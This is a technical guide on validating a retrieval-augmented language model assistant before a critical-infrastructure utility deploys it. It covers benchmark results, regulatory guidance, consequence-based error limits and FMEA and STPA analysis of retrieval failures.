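# Validating retrieval and guardrails before deploying a language model assistant in critical infrastructure

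## What the assistant consists of, and why a model's score is not enough

A language model assistant is software that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Electricity, gas and water utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure use such assistants so that staff can ask a question instead of searching through procedures, equipment manuals and technical standards. Someone about to switch a circuit or open a valve could receive a wrong answer, so an operator needs evidence that the assistant is fit for the work before anyone relies on it.

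Validation means gathering evidence that a system suits its intended use in its real setting. Verification is narrower and shows only that a system meets its specification. An assistant that returns text within the specified two seconds passes verification on that point, even if the text describes equipment the operator scrapped years ago.

The word "assistant" covers the whole deployed system: the language model, the operator's document collection, the search over it, the filters and the user interface. The base model is the language model alone. Published scores mostly describe base models rather than the assistants that staff use.

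### How utilities use assistants now

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a non-profit research organisation that works with utilities. Its magazine, EPRI Journal (2026), lists the main uses that utilities are exploring: summarising technical documents, answering engineering questions, drafting procedures and supporting decisions. At a webinar in March 2026, EPRI (2026) presented two of its own prototypes. aLLarMa answers plain-language questions about grid alarms, and Raphson sets up and runs grid studies and can draw on relay manuals, standards and step-by-step guides. EPRI says aLLarMa's guardrails can "eliminate hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That claim seems too strong. aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model, which should make it hard for the model to invent an alarm record, but the model can still explain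 a real alarm wrongly.

Surveys suggest that adoption is well under way, though the figures are self-reported. In an S&P Global survey, 35% of energy and utility companies described generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, as "fully integrated" across the organisation, and the companies expected that share to reach 49% within a year. The label could cover anything from an office writing aid to a control-room tool. In a National Grid Partners survey reported by the trade publication Utility Dive, 42% of utilities planned targeted AI deployments over two years. The firm's head of investments said that most utilities lack the expertise to embed AI across their operations alone and may need help from startups, though the firm invests in startups and so has an interest in that view. If it is true, many operators will be validating systems they did not build.

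On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with the policies and procedures that govern them. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The risks the commission listed include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities must also report twice a year and state whether they use classical machine learning or generative models, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

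Most of the AI uses that New York's utilities have named publicly are not document assistants. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. An inventory will show the commission where assistants exist, but the operator must show that their answers are right.

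### One question, from document to decision

A hypothetical transmission utility, which runs high-voltage lines and substations, has an assistant for its field and control-room staff. The assistant holds 12,000 controlled documents (documents whose current revision the utility formally tracks) and receives 500 questions a day. It is read-only, so it can display text but cannot change a record or send a command to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. It can therefore cause harm only through the people who use it. Each percentage point of wrong answers means five wrong answers a day, or about 1,800 a year.

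A technician at the invented utility asks how long to wait after disconnecting capacitor bank 3 before earthing it. Capacitors stay charged after they are disconnected, so earthing the bank too soon can kill. Suppose the current procedure requires a wait of ten minutes and a withdrawn revision required five.

The retrieval layer is the set of components that store documents, search them and pass selected text to the model. Much of its work happens before anyone asks a question, including splitting each document into passages (also called chunks), often a few hundred words long. If a split puts the ten-minute rule in one passage and the longer wait for a bank with a damaged discharge resistor in the next, a search may return the rule without its exception.

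An index then makes the passages searchable. Many systems store each passage's words, labels such as its revision number, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An error here can be purely clerical, as when someone withdraws an old revision from the document system but nobody removes it from the index.

The technician's question first goes through a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks, changes or flags a question, a retrieved passage or an answer. This guardrail might block requests for permission to switch equipment, because only the control room can give it. It might also misclassify the technician's question as such a request and block it, and the technician would then rely on memory.

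If the question gets through, the search compares it with the index and returns perhaps fifty candidate passages. Instructions for capacitor banks are similar across manufacturers, so the search can easily return the right sentence for the wrong bank. A reranker, usually a second, slower model, scores each candidate against the question and keeps the best few, say five. If it ranks the current procedure sixth, the base model never receives it.

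The base model then receives the question, the five passages and the operator's standing instructions, and writes an answer. The utility wants the answer to be grounded, meaning that the retrieved passages support every factual claim in it. If that isn't possible, the utility wants the assistant to abstain, meaning that it says it lacks the evidence to answer. The base model may instead give a waiting time that was common in its training text.

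A second guardrail compares the draft answer with the passages. If the withdrawn revision is among the five passages, it supports the answer "five minutes", and the guardrail lets that answer through even though it is wrong.

The technician comes last, sees the answer with a link to its source, and decides whether to open it. The error here is to act on the answer without checking it, and nothing in the wording will prompt a check. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that correct and incorrect numbers appear with the same confidence and format, so an operator cannot judge them without re-running the trusted tool. For a document assistant, the equivalent is opening the controlled procedure, which takes the time that the utility bought the assistant to save.

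A stronger base model would help in some of these places. It might detect that two revisions disagree, but it cannot use a passage it never receives. The components around the model can matter just as much. Rojas and colleagues had a language model schedule electric vehicle charging, first alone and then with an optimisation program it could call. On the same data, adding the program cut unmet charging demand by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5. In another of their tests, however, a system with such support repaired only 17 of 39 contingency cases, which are simulated equipment failures that push a grid past its limits.

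### What EPRI's benchmark measured

The best-known test of base models on power-sector questions comes from EPRI, which published its first results on December 9, 2025. The test grew out of EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium, which began work in 2025 on AI tailored to the power sector, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) credits 94 subject-matter experts with writing and reviewing the questions, which cover 35 domains.

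EPRI tested the models in three phases. In the first, the models answered multiple-choice questions without outside tools. In the second, they answered the same questions with access to web search. In the third, they wrote short answers to a subset of the questions, which EPRI had rewritten for this purpose. EPRI ran each model three times per phase because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It then took the median of the three scores and calculated a 95% confidence interval around it. The scores below come from EPRI's slides for the *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (November 2025).

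| Model (tested in 2025) | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

A utility that chose its base model by the scores in the first column would have picked the model that did worst in the last. The last column is closer to the work of staff, who ask open questions, and its scores are 21 to 36 points lower than those for multiple choice with search. Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. If every question had offered four options, a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 88%, only four points more. Recognising a correct answer on a list is easier than producing one. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of questions, since the third phase used only a subset.

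Models scored lower on the hardest questions. EPRI reports scores of 46 to 71% for the top models on expert-level open-ended questions. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reported 63% for GPT-5 and 46 to 59% for the other four models in the release. The top scores differ, but by either figure the best model got more than a quarter of the expert questions wrong.

The percentages in the table are not plain shares of questions answered correctly. EPRI weighted each question by difficulty: 1 for an easy question at early-career level, 2 for one suited to an experienced engineer, and 3 for one that calls for a specialist. The score is the total weight of the correctly answered questions divided by the total weight of all questions:

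weighted score = (1 × easy right + 2 × medium right + 3 × hard right) ÷ (1 × easy asked + 2 × medium asked + 3 × hard asked)

Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right, 24 of 30 medium ones and 10 of 20 hard ones. Its plain score is 79%, and its weighted score is (45 + 48 + 30) ÷ (50 + 60 + 60), or 72%. The weighting keeps a large number of easy questions from inflating the score, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong answer. The capacitor question is easy because any trained technician knows where to find the answer, so it would count a third as much as an obscure question about transient simulation where a wrong answer could hurt nobody.

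### What a small average gain can hide

Web search added between 0 and 4 points to the multiple-choice scores. This average gain is the share of answers that search corrected minus the share that it spoiled. Neither share can be worked out from the gain alone, so search may have changed many answers even where the score barely moved.

Suppose a model's score on 2,000 equally weighted questions rises from 87% to 88% when it can search, from 1,740 right answers to 1,760. Search may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or it may have corrected 140 and spoiled 120. In the second case, about 7% of the answers that used to be right are now wrong, and the net gain of 20 could be due to chance. Both systems score 88%, but the first is safe to switch on, while the second has a serious fault in its sources. An operator can distinguish them only by comparing the answers question by question,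 with and without retrieval, and reading the ones that got worse. EPRI saw enough of this problem to warn, in a graphic of its main findings, that web search brings in irrelevant or misleading content.

Newer models have since replaced all four in the table, so its figures from late 2025 don't show what a current model would score. EPRI adds models to a live site, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, as it tests them. An operator comparing base models should take the scores from there and write down the date. The general pattern still held in July 2026, when EPRI's summary on the site described open-ended answers as harder than multiple choice and the help from web search as slight.

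Even a current score leaves out most of the assistant. In EPRI's test, the models searched the open internet, whereas the invented utility's assistant searches 12,000 documents that the utility controls. That collection should contain less unreliable material, but it will also contain near-identical procedures and superseded revisions, which the open web test did not cover. EPRI expects that the largest gains may come from combining models with a utility's own data, tools and guardrails, and it plans pilots with member utilities to measure accuracy, trust and operational effect.

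In EPRI Journal, EPRI advises that, for now, a utility that turns on retrieval should validate the retrieval layer and not rely on an evaluation of the model. For open-weight models, which a utility can download and run on its own servers, EPRI also recommends domain-specific tests of performance, robustness and operational fit. There is no obvious reason to limit these tests to open-weight models. Retrieval can be excellent on a test set worded like the manuals and still fail a crew that asks about bank 3 by a local nickname, on a phone with a weak signal.

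The two checks need separate results because a single score for the finished answer does not show which part to repair when the answer is wrong. The answer may also be right by accident. The base model could produce "ten minutes" from its training text even though the search found nothing useful, and it would keep giving that answer after the utility changed the procedure.

EPRI also advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact, and to require human review for work that affects safety, reliability or compliance. The capacitor question meets neither of the conditions for a first use, because a wrong waiting time looks as plausible as the right one and the technician may not discover the mistake until touching a bank that is still charged.

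## Deciding what the assistant may be used for and how good it must be

Before testing whether its assistant answers the capacitor question correctly, the utility has to decide whether the assistant should answer it at all. It should write that decision down before testing, because a team that has seen the results will be tempted to permit whatever the assistant happened to do well.

### Whether the job needs a language model

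The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies advise operators to ask first whether the job needs AI. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, released on December 3, 2025, recommends comparing AI with other technologies and checking whether an established capability would meet the need. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. The operator should also consider whether it can maintain the system and protect the extra hardware and software it brings.

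The invented utility's established capability is the keyword search in its document system, so the utility should find out why staff struggle with it. If the search returns withdrawn revisions, a simple filter on revision status would fix the problem, and an assistant that used the same unfiltered collection would have the same fault. If staff don't know the official name for a piece of equipment, a search by meaning might be enough, without generated text. The case for a language model is strongest where staff need a draft or an answer that combines several documents.

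The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It covers the problem, the goal, the main risk, the people affected and the data required. It also sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The plan is a good template, except that its only target for false alarms is that they be "rare", so a utility that copied it exactly would not know how many errors to accept.

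### The statement of use

A statement of use records who may use the assistant, for what, with which documents, and what they may do with an answer. The invented utility's version could look like this:

| Item | Invented utility's statement of use |
|---|---|
| Users | Trained field technicians, maintenance planners and control-room staff; no contractors |
| Questions covered | Drafting, look-up in manuals and standards, maintenance planning |
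| Questions excluded | Switching, protection settings and safety decisions; the assistant shows only a link to the source document |
| Documents | Current revisions of the 12,000 controlled documents; no emails or web pages |
| Connection to OT | None; the assistant is read-only and has no access to control systems |
| After an answer | Planners open the cited source before they issue a work order; nobody operates equipment on the strength of an answer |
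| If the assistant fails | Staff return to the document system's ordinary search |

Exclusions have to be specific enough to test. Two engineers would probably agree on whether a question asks for a waiting time before earthing, but they could disagree on whether it is "safety-critical". The row on what happens after an answer matters just as much, because an error that would be a nuisance in a first draft could be a hazard in a work order.

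The documents also need protection. CISA and its partners list network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information among the data that attackers value most, partly because it stays useful for so long. The full statement should therefore specify where the utility keeps the assistant's copy of them and whether a vendor can read it. The last row follows the agencies' recommendation to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when performance falls too low, which only works if staff still know how to use the old search.

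### Where the assistant sits in relation to OT

Engineers often describe an infrastructure operator's systems with the Purdue Model, which ranks them from the physical process up to the business network. Level 0 holds field devices such as sensors and actuators, and level 1 holds the controllers that run them. Level 2 systems supervise a single process and include the screens that staff watch. Level 3 covers a whole site, including the databases that store its process history. Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise and business networks. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from operational technology.

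The hypothetical assistant runs at level 4, away from the controllers, but a technician can read a waiting time there and act on it at level 0, and no firewall inspects information that a person carries between levels. If the utility later wants the assistant to show live equipment status, the agencies recommend that the OT network push the data out, so that the assistant never has standing access to that network.

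The agencies' firmest statement about language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. The invented utility applies this to advice as well, although a vendor could argue that the wording permits an assistant that only advises while people make the decisions. The utility does so because the agencies are worried that a model will make up something plausible and that operators will act on it, which can happen whoever formally decides.

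The agencies also list what operators should demand from vendors of OT products. For an assistant, the main demands would be:

- a contract that describes the AI features explicitly;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and details of where its models run;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice;
- a data policy that covers storage, encryption and whether the vendor may train models on the operator's data;
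- an answer on whether the product can run on the operator's premises without a constant internet connection;
- the ability to switch AI features off.

An operator should require the vendor to give notice before replacing the base model, since test results for the old model may not hold for the new one.

All of this guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties, but an operator who departs from it would be wise to record why.

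### When EU law treats an assistant as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its heavier duties fall on systems it classes as high-risk. An infrastructure system is high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add the condition that the user must be an operator that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

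The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers explained that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" do not qualify unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

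Most of what the invented assistant does would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", and its examples include AI that helps staff use a technical guide for network maintenance.

The capacitor question is harder to classify. Telling a technician when it is safe to earth a capacitor bank is hardly a non-safety aspect of user assistance, because a wrong answer could kill. But the Commission's draft counts a system as a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and an interlock that blocks the earthing of a charged bank might count as one. Law firms have stressed different parts of the test. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure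 Spotlight* describes a "narrow gateway" for infrastructure systems, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure route can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

The electricity examples in the European Commission's draft don't settle the matter. Two of them describe systems that detect anomalies in grid data. The Commission classifies the one that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, but not the one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check. The Commission released the draft on May 19, 2026, before the amendment became law, and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

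In the Commission's reading, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. An operator therefore cannot escape the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement helps only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as preparatory work. Changing the purpose is more effective. If the statement of use excludes safety decisions and the assistant in practice shows only a link for them, the utility has a much better argument that the assistant is not a safety component.

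The statement also affects who carries the duties. Under the Act, a utility that builds its own assistant is the provider, and one that repurposes a purchased assistant for a high-risk use becomes the provider of that system. The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

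The July amendment also delayed the high-risk rules. Those for infrastructure, originally due on August 2, 2026, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Utilities should not rely much on this exemption, because replacing an assistant's base model might count as a significant change.

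As of December 2026, no high-risk duty yet applies to an infrastructure assistant. Its operator must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, whatever the system's risk class. The technical standards for the high-risk rules are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

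### What NIST has published so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more specific advice. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated April 7, announced a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure operators. The new version should help operators choose risk management practices and turn their requirements into terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

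The note lists several needs that the profile will address, including deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output, which will be difficult for language models but easy for a search that returns a link. The note's examples don't include a plain document assistant. The closest is a "deterministic diagnostic assistant" that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations.

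NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators to join a community of interest and comment on the work. NIST does not appear to have released a draft of the profile since April. Neither the concept note nor the joint guidance contains error limits, so for now each operator has to set its own.

### Sorting uses by consequence

The invented utility groups the assistant's uses into consequence classes, so that uses in the same class have similar effects when an answer is wrong. Each class has its own acceptance limit, the highest error rate at which the utility may approve those uses, because a single limit would be too strict for drafting emails or far too loose for switching.

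Two properties determine the class: severity, meaning the worst plausible result of acting on a wrong answer, and how easily someone would notice the error before it did harm. EPRI's advice on first uses is based on the same two properties.

| Class | Uses | Likely harm from a wrong answer | When someone would notice | Limit on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting and look-up | Lost time and rework | Usually soon, during the same task | 8% |
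| 2 | Maintenance planning | Missed work or damaged equipment | Often at review, sometimes much later | 1% |
| 3 | Switching, protection settings, safety decisions | Injury, death or loss of supply | Often only when the harm occurs | No written answer, only a link |

Decisions about what the assistant may be used for should consider how easily people would notice an error, as well as how severe it would be. For example, protection settings determine when a relay disconnects faulty equipment. A wrong setting may have no visible effect for years, until a fault occurs and the relay fails to act. A wrong part number could delay a repair, but the storekeeper or the technician will probably see that the part doesn't fit.

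The utility should sort questions by what the user could do with the answer rather than by the type of document it comes from. The same maintenance manual can contain a part number (class 1) and a safe clearance distance (class 3). Sometimes the user's purpose is unclear from the question. "How long does capacitor bank 3 take to discharge?" might come from a trainer preparing slides or from a technician standing beside the bank, so the utility should put it in class 3. The trainer then spends an extra minute opening the document, which is worth it to protect the technician.

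### Justifying the limits

The utility needs to define a wrong answer before it can apply an error limit. A reasonable definition covers any answer that is false, out of date, about the wrong equipment, or missing a condition that would change what the user does. The error rate is then the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. This excludes abstentions, which would lower the rate without making the answers more accurate. If an assistant receives 100 questions, abstains on 40 and answers 6 wrongly, its error rate is 6% of questions but 10% of answers. It would pass the class 1 limit at 6% but fail at 10%, which is the risk that an answer the user receives is wrong.

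The natural starting point for a limit is how well staff find answers today. The utility can take a sample of real questions, ask staff to answer them with the existing search, and have experts grade the answers without knowing who or what produced them. Staff should be free to phone a colleague if they normally do, so that the utility compares the assistant with the way they actually work.

In class 1, where a mistake mainly costs time, the utility can trade some accuracy for speed. The assistant breaks even when the time that it saves equals the time lost to its additional errors:

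break-even error rate = today's error rate + (minutes saved per question ÷ minutes lost per wrong answer)

Suppose the invented utility finds that staff get 3% of class 1 questions wrong today, that the assistant saves five minutes per question, and that a wrong answer takes 100 minutes on average to discover and correct. The break-even error rate is then 3% + 5 ÷ 100, or 8%, which is why the utility set its limit there. At 8% the assistant saves no time overall, so the limit is the worst acceptable result and should not be the target. At 5% it would save a net three minutes per question. The break-even rate depends heavily on how long a wrong answer takes to discover and correct. If that takes 200 minutes, the rate falls to 5.5%.

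In class 2 the utility does not accept extra errors in return for speed, so if its planners get 1% of these questions wrong today, the limit for the assistant is 1%. The utility should then convert that rate into a number of wrong answers a year. If 80 of the 500 daily questions belong to class 2 and the assistant answers them all, a 1% error rate produces about 290 wrong answers a year. If reviewers catch 19 out of 20, around 15 reach the field. If they catch only four out of five, nearly 60 do. The utility won't know which figure to expect until it has tested its reviewers, and the maintenance manager has to decide whether either is tolerable.

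A utility has good reasons to set the assistant's error limit below the current human rate where it can. Different employees make different mistakes, while an assistant with an outdated passage in its index may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Someone whose search fails also knows they still don't have the answer, but someone who gets a fluent wrong answer stops looking. It would still be a mistake to demand perfection from the assistant while ignoring the errors that staff already make with the old search.

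The utility sets no percentage target for class 3. With 20 such questions a day, even an error rate of 0.1% would mean about seven wrong answers a year to questions where a mistake could kill someone. Showing that the rate was that low would take thousands of test questions, and the benefit would be small because the technician should open the procedure anyway.

Showing only a link reduces the risk but does not remove it. The link could lead to the withdrawn revision, so the assistant should take the link from the document system's register of current revisions, not from its own index. The assistant also has to recognise class 3 questions. If it mistook one in 20 of them for look-up, one question a day about switching, protection settings or safety would get a written answer under a limit the utility had set for drafting.

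## Listing how the assistant can fail before testing it

The utility should list the ways the assistant could fail before anyone writes test questions. The acceptance limits set how many wrong answers the utility will tolerate, but they don't help the team find them. Without a list, the team will tend to choose questions that the documents answer clearly, because those are the easiest to grade. It is unlikely to check, for example, what happens when a table loses a column on import.

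Engineers have two established methods for listing how a system can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part of the system and work out what happens if it fails. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from a harm and work back to the actions that could cause it, including cases where no part has failed.

### FMEA step by step

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out six steps. For the invented utility's index, they would go like this:

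1. List what the part has to do. The index has to hold the current revision of every controlled document and nothing else.
2. List its failure modes, the specific ways it could fail to do that. It might still hold a withdrawn revision.
3. Find the causes. Someone withdraws the revision in the document system, but nobody removes it from the index.
4. Trace the effects, first nearby and then across the whole system. The search returns the old passage, the base model repeats it, and a planner issues a work order with an outdated inspection interval.
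5. Score the failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN).
6. Choose actions that reduce the risk.

The team needs people from several jobs. A software engineer knows how the import works, but it may take a technician to point out that two substations have almost the same name.

A higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice, and a 10 means that almost nobody would notice it in time. For occurrence, the invented utility uses 2 for once in ten years, 4 for once a year, 6 for once a month, 8 for once a week and 10 for every day. Its scores below are guesses because it has not tested anything yet. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

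| Failure mode (invented example) | Cause | Effect | Means of detection | S × O × D = RPN | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded revision | Old revision stays in the index after withdrawal | Planner uses an outdated inspection interval | Compare revision number with the register | 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 | Withdraw documents, then ask about what changed |
| Similar but wrong substation | Near-identical manuals | Work order describes another site's equipment | Site name in the cited source | 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 | Ask the same question about paired sites |
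| Table garbled on import | Import software shifts a column | Answer gives a value from the wrong row | Compare with the original page | 7 × 6 × 8 = 336 | Import tables with known values and check each cell |
| Warning separated from its step | Document split between the two | Work order omits a precaution | Read the whole section | 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 | Ask about steps that carry warnings |
| Answer without evidence | Search finds nothing useful and the base model answers anyway | Staff order a part that doesn't exist | Cited passage doesn't support the answer | 5 × 8 × 6 = 240 | Ask questions the documents can't answer |
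| Passage shown without permission | Index lacks the document's access labels | Network diagram reaches the wrong person | Review of access logs | 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 | Ask from accounts with different permissions |
| Tampered document | Someone with editing rights alters the text | Everyone who asks gets the false instruction | Compare file with the approved copy | 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 | Plant altered files in a test copy |
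| Guardrail blocks an urgent question | Filter mistakes it for a forbidden request | Crew loses time in an outage or relies on memory | User sees the refusal at once | 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 | Ask real urgent questions in crews' own words |
| Class 3 question treated as look-up | Ambiguous wording | Technician gets a written waiting time and earths a charged bank | Technician opens the procedure | 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 | Reword class 3 questions in many ways |
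| Base model changes without notice | Vendor updates it | Earlier test results no longer apply | Model version in the logs | 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 | Repeat a fixed set of questions after each change |

In the first row, severity is 7 because a missed inspection could damage a transformer. Occurrence is 6 because the team expects the failure about once a month. Planners have to open the cited source, but it is the withdrawn revision and agrees with the answer, so detection is also 7. The RPN is 7 × 6 × 7, or 294.

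Suppose the utility then starts comparing the index with the register of current revisions every night, and now expects the failure only once a year. Occurrence falls to 4, which lowers the RPN to 196. Severity stays at 7 because the work order would be just as wrong if the failure happened.

### The dispute over multiplying the scores

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Those that used FMEA typically set a cut-off risk priority number (RPN) above which the team had to reduce the risk.

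The main objection is that the scores are ranks, which show order but not distance. Quality Digest, a trade magazine for quality managers, explains that even adding numbers only makes sense if the steps between them are equal. The invented utility's scores have unequal steps. Moving from 4 to 6 on its occurrence scale makes a failure twelve times as frequent but raises the RPN by only 50%.

In the table, an answer without evidence and a class 3 question treated as look-up both score 240, though the first wastes a delivery and the second could kill someone. With a cut-off of 250, the utility would act on the garbled-table failure and ignore the failure that could kill someone. The scale is also uneven, because the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 give only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000.

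The car industry has moved away from the RPN. Under its older practice, teams already had to give attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest (2020). The current handbook, by the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA, replaces the RPN with an "action priority", as VDA QMC (2023) explains. The team looks up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), added other ways of calculating the RPN and a criticality matrix, a grid that plots severity against likelihood. These alternatives still depend on the team's guesses, but action priority makes it much harder for a good detection score to mask a failure that could kill someone.

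Multiplication is valid when the quantities have real units. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity when it occurs. If the invented assistant gives one answer a week without evidence, and each takes 100 minutes to discover and correct, the loss is about 87 hours a year, which the utility can compare with the cost of a fix. It can't as easily measure a death in hours. Pan and colleagues also warn that failures of AI agents are often harmless but occasionally catastrophic, so an average may reveal little about the worst cases.

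The simplest policy for the invented utility is to drop the RPN and sort the table by severity, then by frequency. This moves the class 3 row and the tampered document to the top, although the tampered document had the second-lowest RPN.

### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA can miss accidents that involve no failed part. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

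STPA has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or system conditions, that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs each process and what information comes back. Next it looks for unsafe control actions, and finally it works out why someone or something might take them.

For the invented utility, the loss is a death or injury and the hazard is that a person earths equipment that is still charged. The technician's control action is to earth capacitor bank 3. STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

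| Type of unsafe action | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The technician starts work without earthing the bank |
| Taken in the wrong situation | The technician earths the bank while it is still connected |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The technician earths the bank before it has discharged |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The technician removes the earth while a colleague is still working |

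The third type can occur even if every component meets its specification. Suppose an inspection crew finds that bank 3 has a damaged discharge resistor, so the bank will stay charged longer. Engineering posts a temporary notice, which the document system shows on the page where staff normally open procedures.

That afternoon the technician asks the assistant how long to wait. The assistant correctly classifies the question as class 3 and shows only a link, taken from the register of current revisions. The link opens the procedure and bypasses the page with the notice. The technician reads that the wait is ten minutes, or longer if the resistor is damaged. The technician has no reason to suspect damage and earths the bank after ten minutes.

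The guardrail, the register, the link and the document system all met their specifications, and the technician followed the current procedure. In STPA's terms, the technician's process model was wrong. Thomas (2024) describes a process model as a controller's beliefs about the process. The old search had kept those beliefs up to date because staff had to go past the notice to reach the procedure. The assistant lacked this function because nobody had recorded it as something the search page did.

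A voltage test before earthing would probably prevent the accident. Leveson and Thomas would still record the unsafe action, because STPA assumes the worst case, where a safeguard may not work. The resulting safety constraint is that anyone who opens a procedure must see the notices in force for it. The utility could meet this constraint by changing the link or showing the notices in the assistant.

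Whether a component has failed can depend on what someone specified it should do. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. They say no individual component appears to have failed. In the invented utility's FMEA, the index has failed, but only because the first step required it to hold current revisions and nothing else.

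Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost, though Leveson developed the method and is not a neutral judge. Hong, Timperley and Kästner call STPA labour-intensive and say that software developers often lack the expertise for it (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). A utility could reasonably use FMEA for the whole assistant and keep STPA for the few actions that could injure someone or cut off supply.

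### What published failure lists leave out

A team can start from a published list of failures. The best-known early one is in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a language model answer from retrieved passages. Barnett and colleagues built a research reviewer, a tutor for university students and a biomedical system, and tested the biomedical system with 1,000 questions on 4,017 documents.

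Their seven failure points are:

- the documents don't contain the answer, but the system responds anyway;
- the search ranks the right document too low;
- the system finds the right document but drops it before the model sees it;
- the model overlooks an answer in front of it;
- the answer has the wrong format;
- the answer is too general or too specific;
- the answer is incomplete.

Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating such a system is feasible only during operation. That is too pessimistic for a utility, which can plant a withdrawn revision in a test copy and see how the assistant responds. But they have a point about users' questions, which are hard to predict before the system is running.

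Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, extended the list to 16 error types in four stages: splitting documents, retrieving passages, reranking them and generating the answer. They asked their own system 3,108 English questions on topics such as finance, law and medicine, and an automatic grader marked 832 answers as wrong. Human annotators then examined a sample and confirmed 377 errors, tracing 77 to splitting, 161 to retrieval, 46 to reranking and 93 to generation. Three-quarters of the errors therefore began before generation, but the annotators always assigned each error to the earliest faulty stage, which favours the earlier stages in this count.

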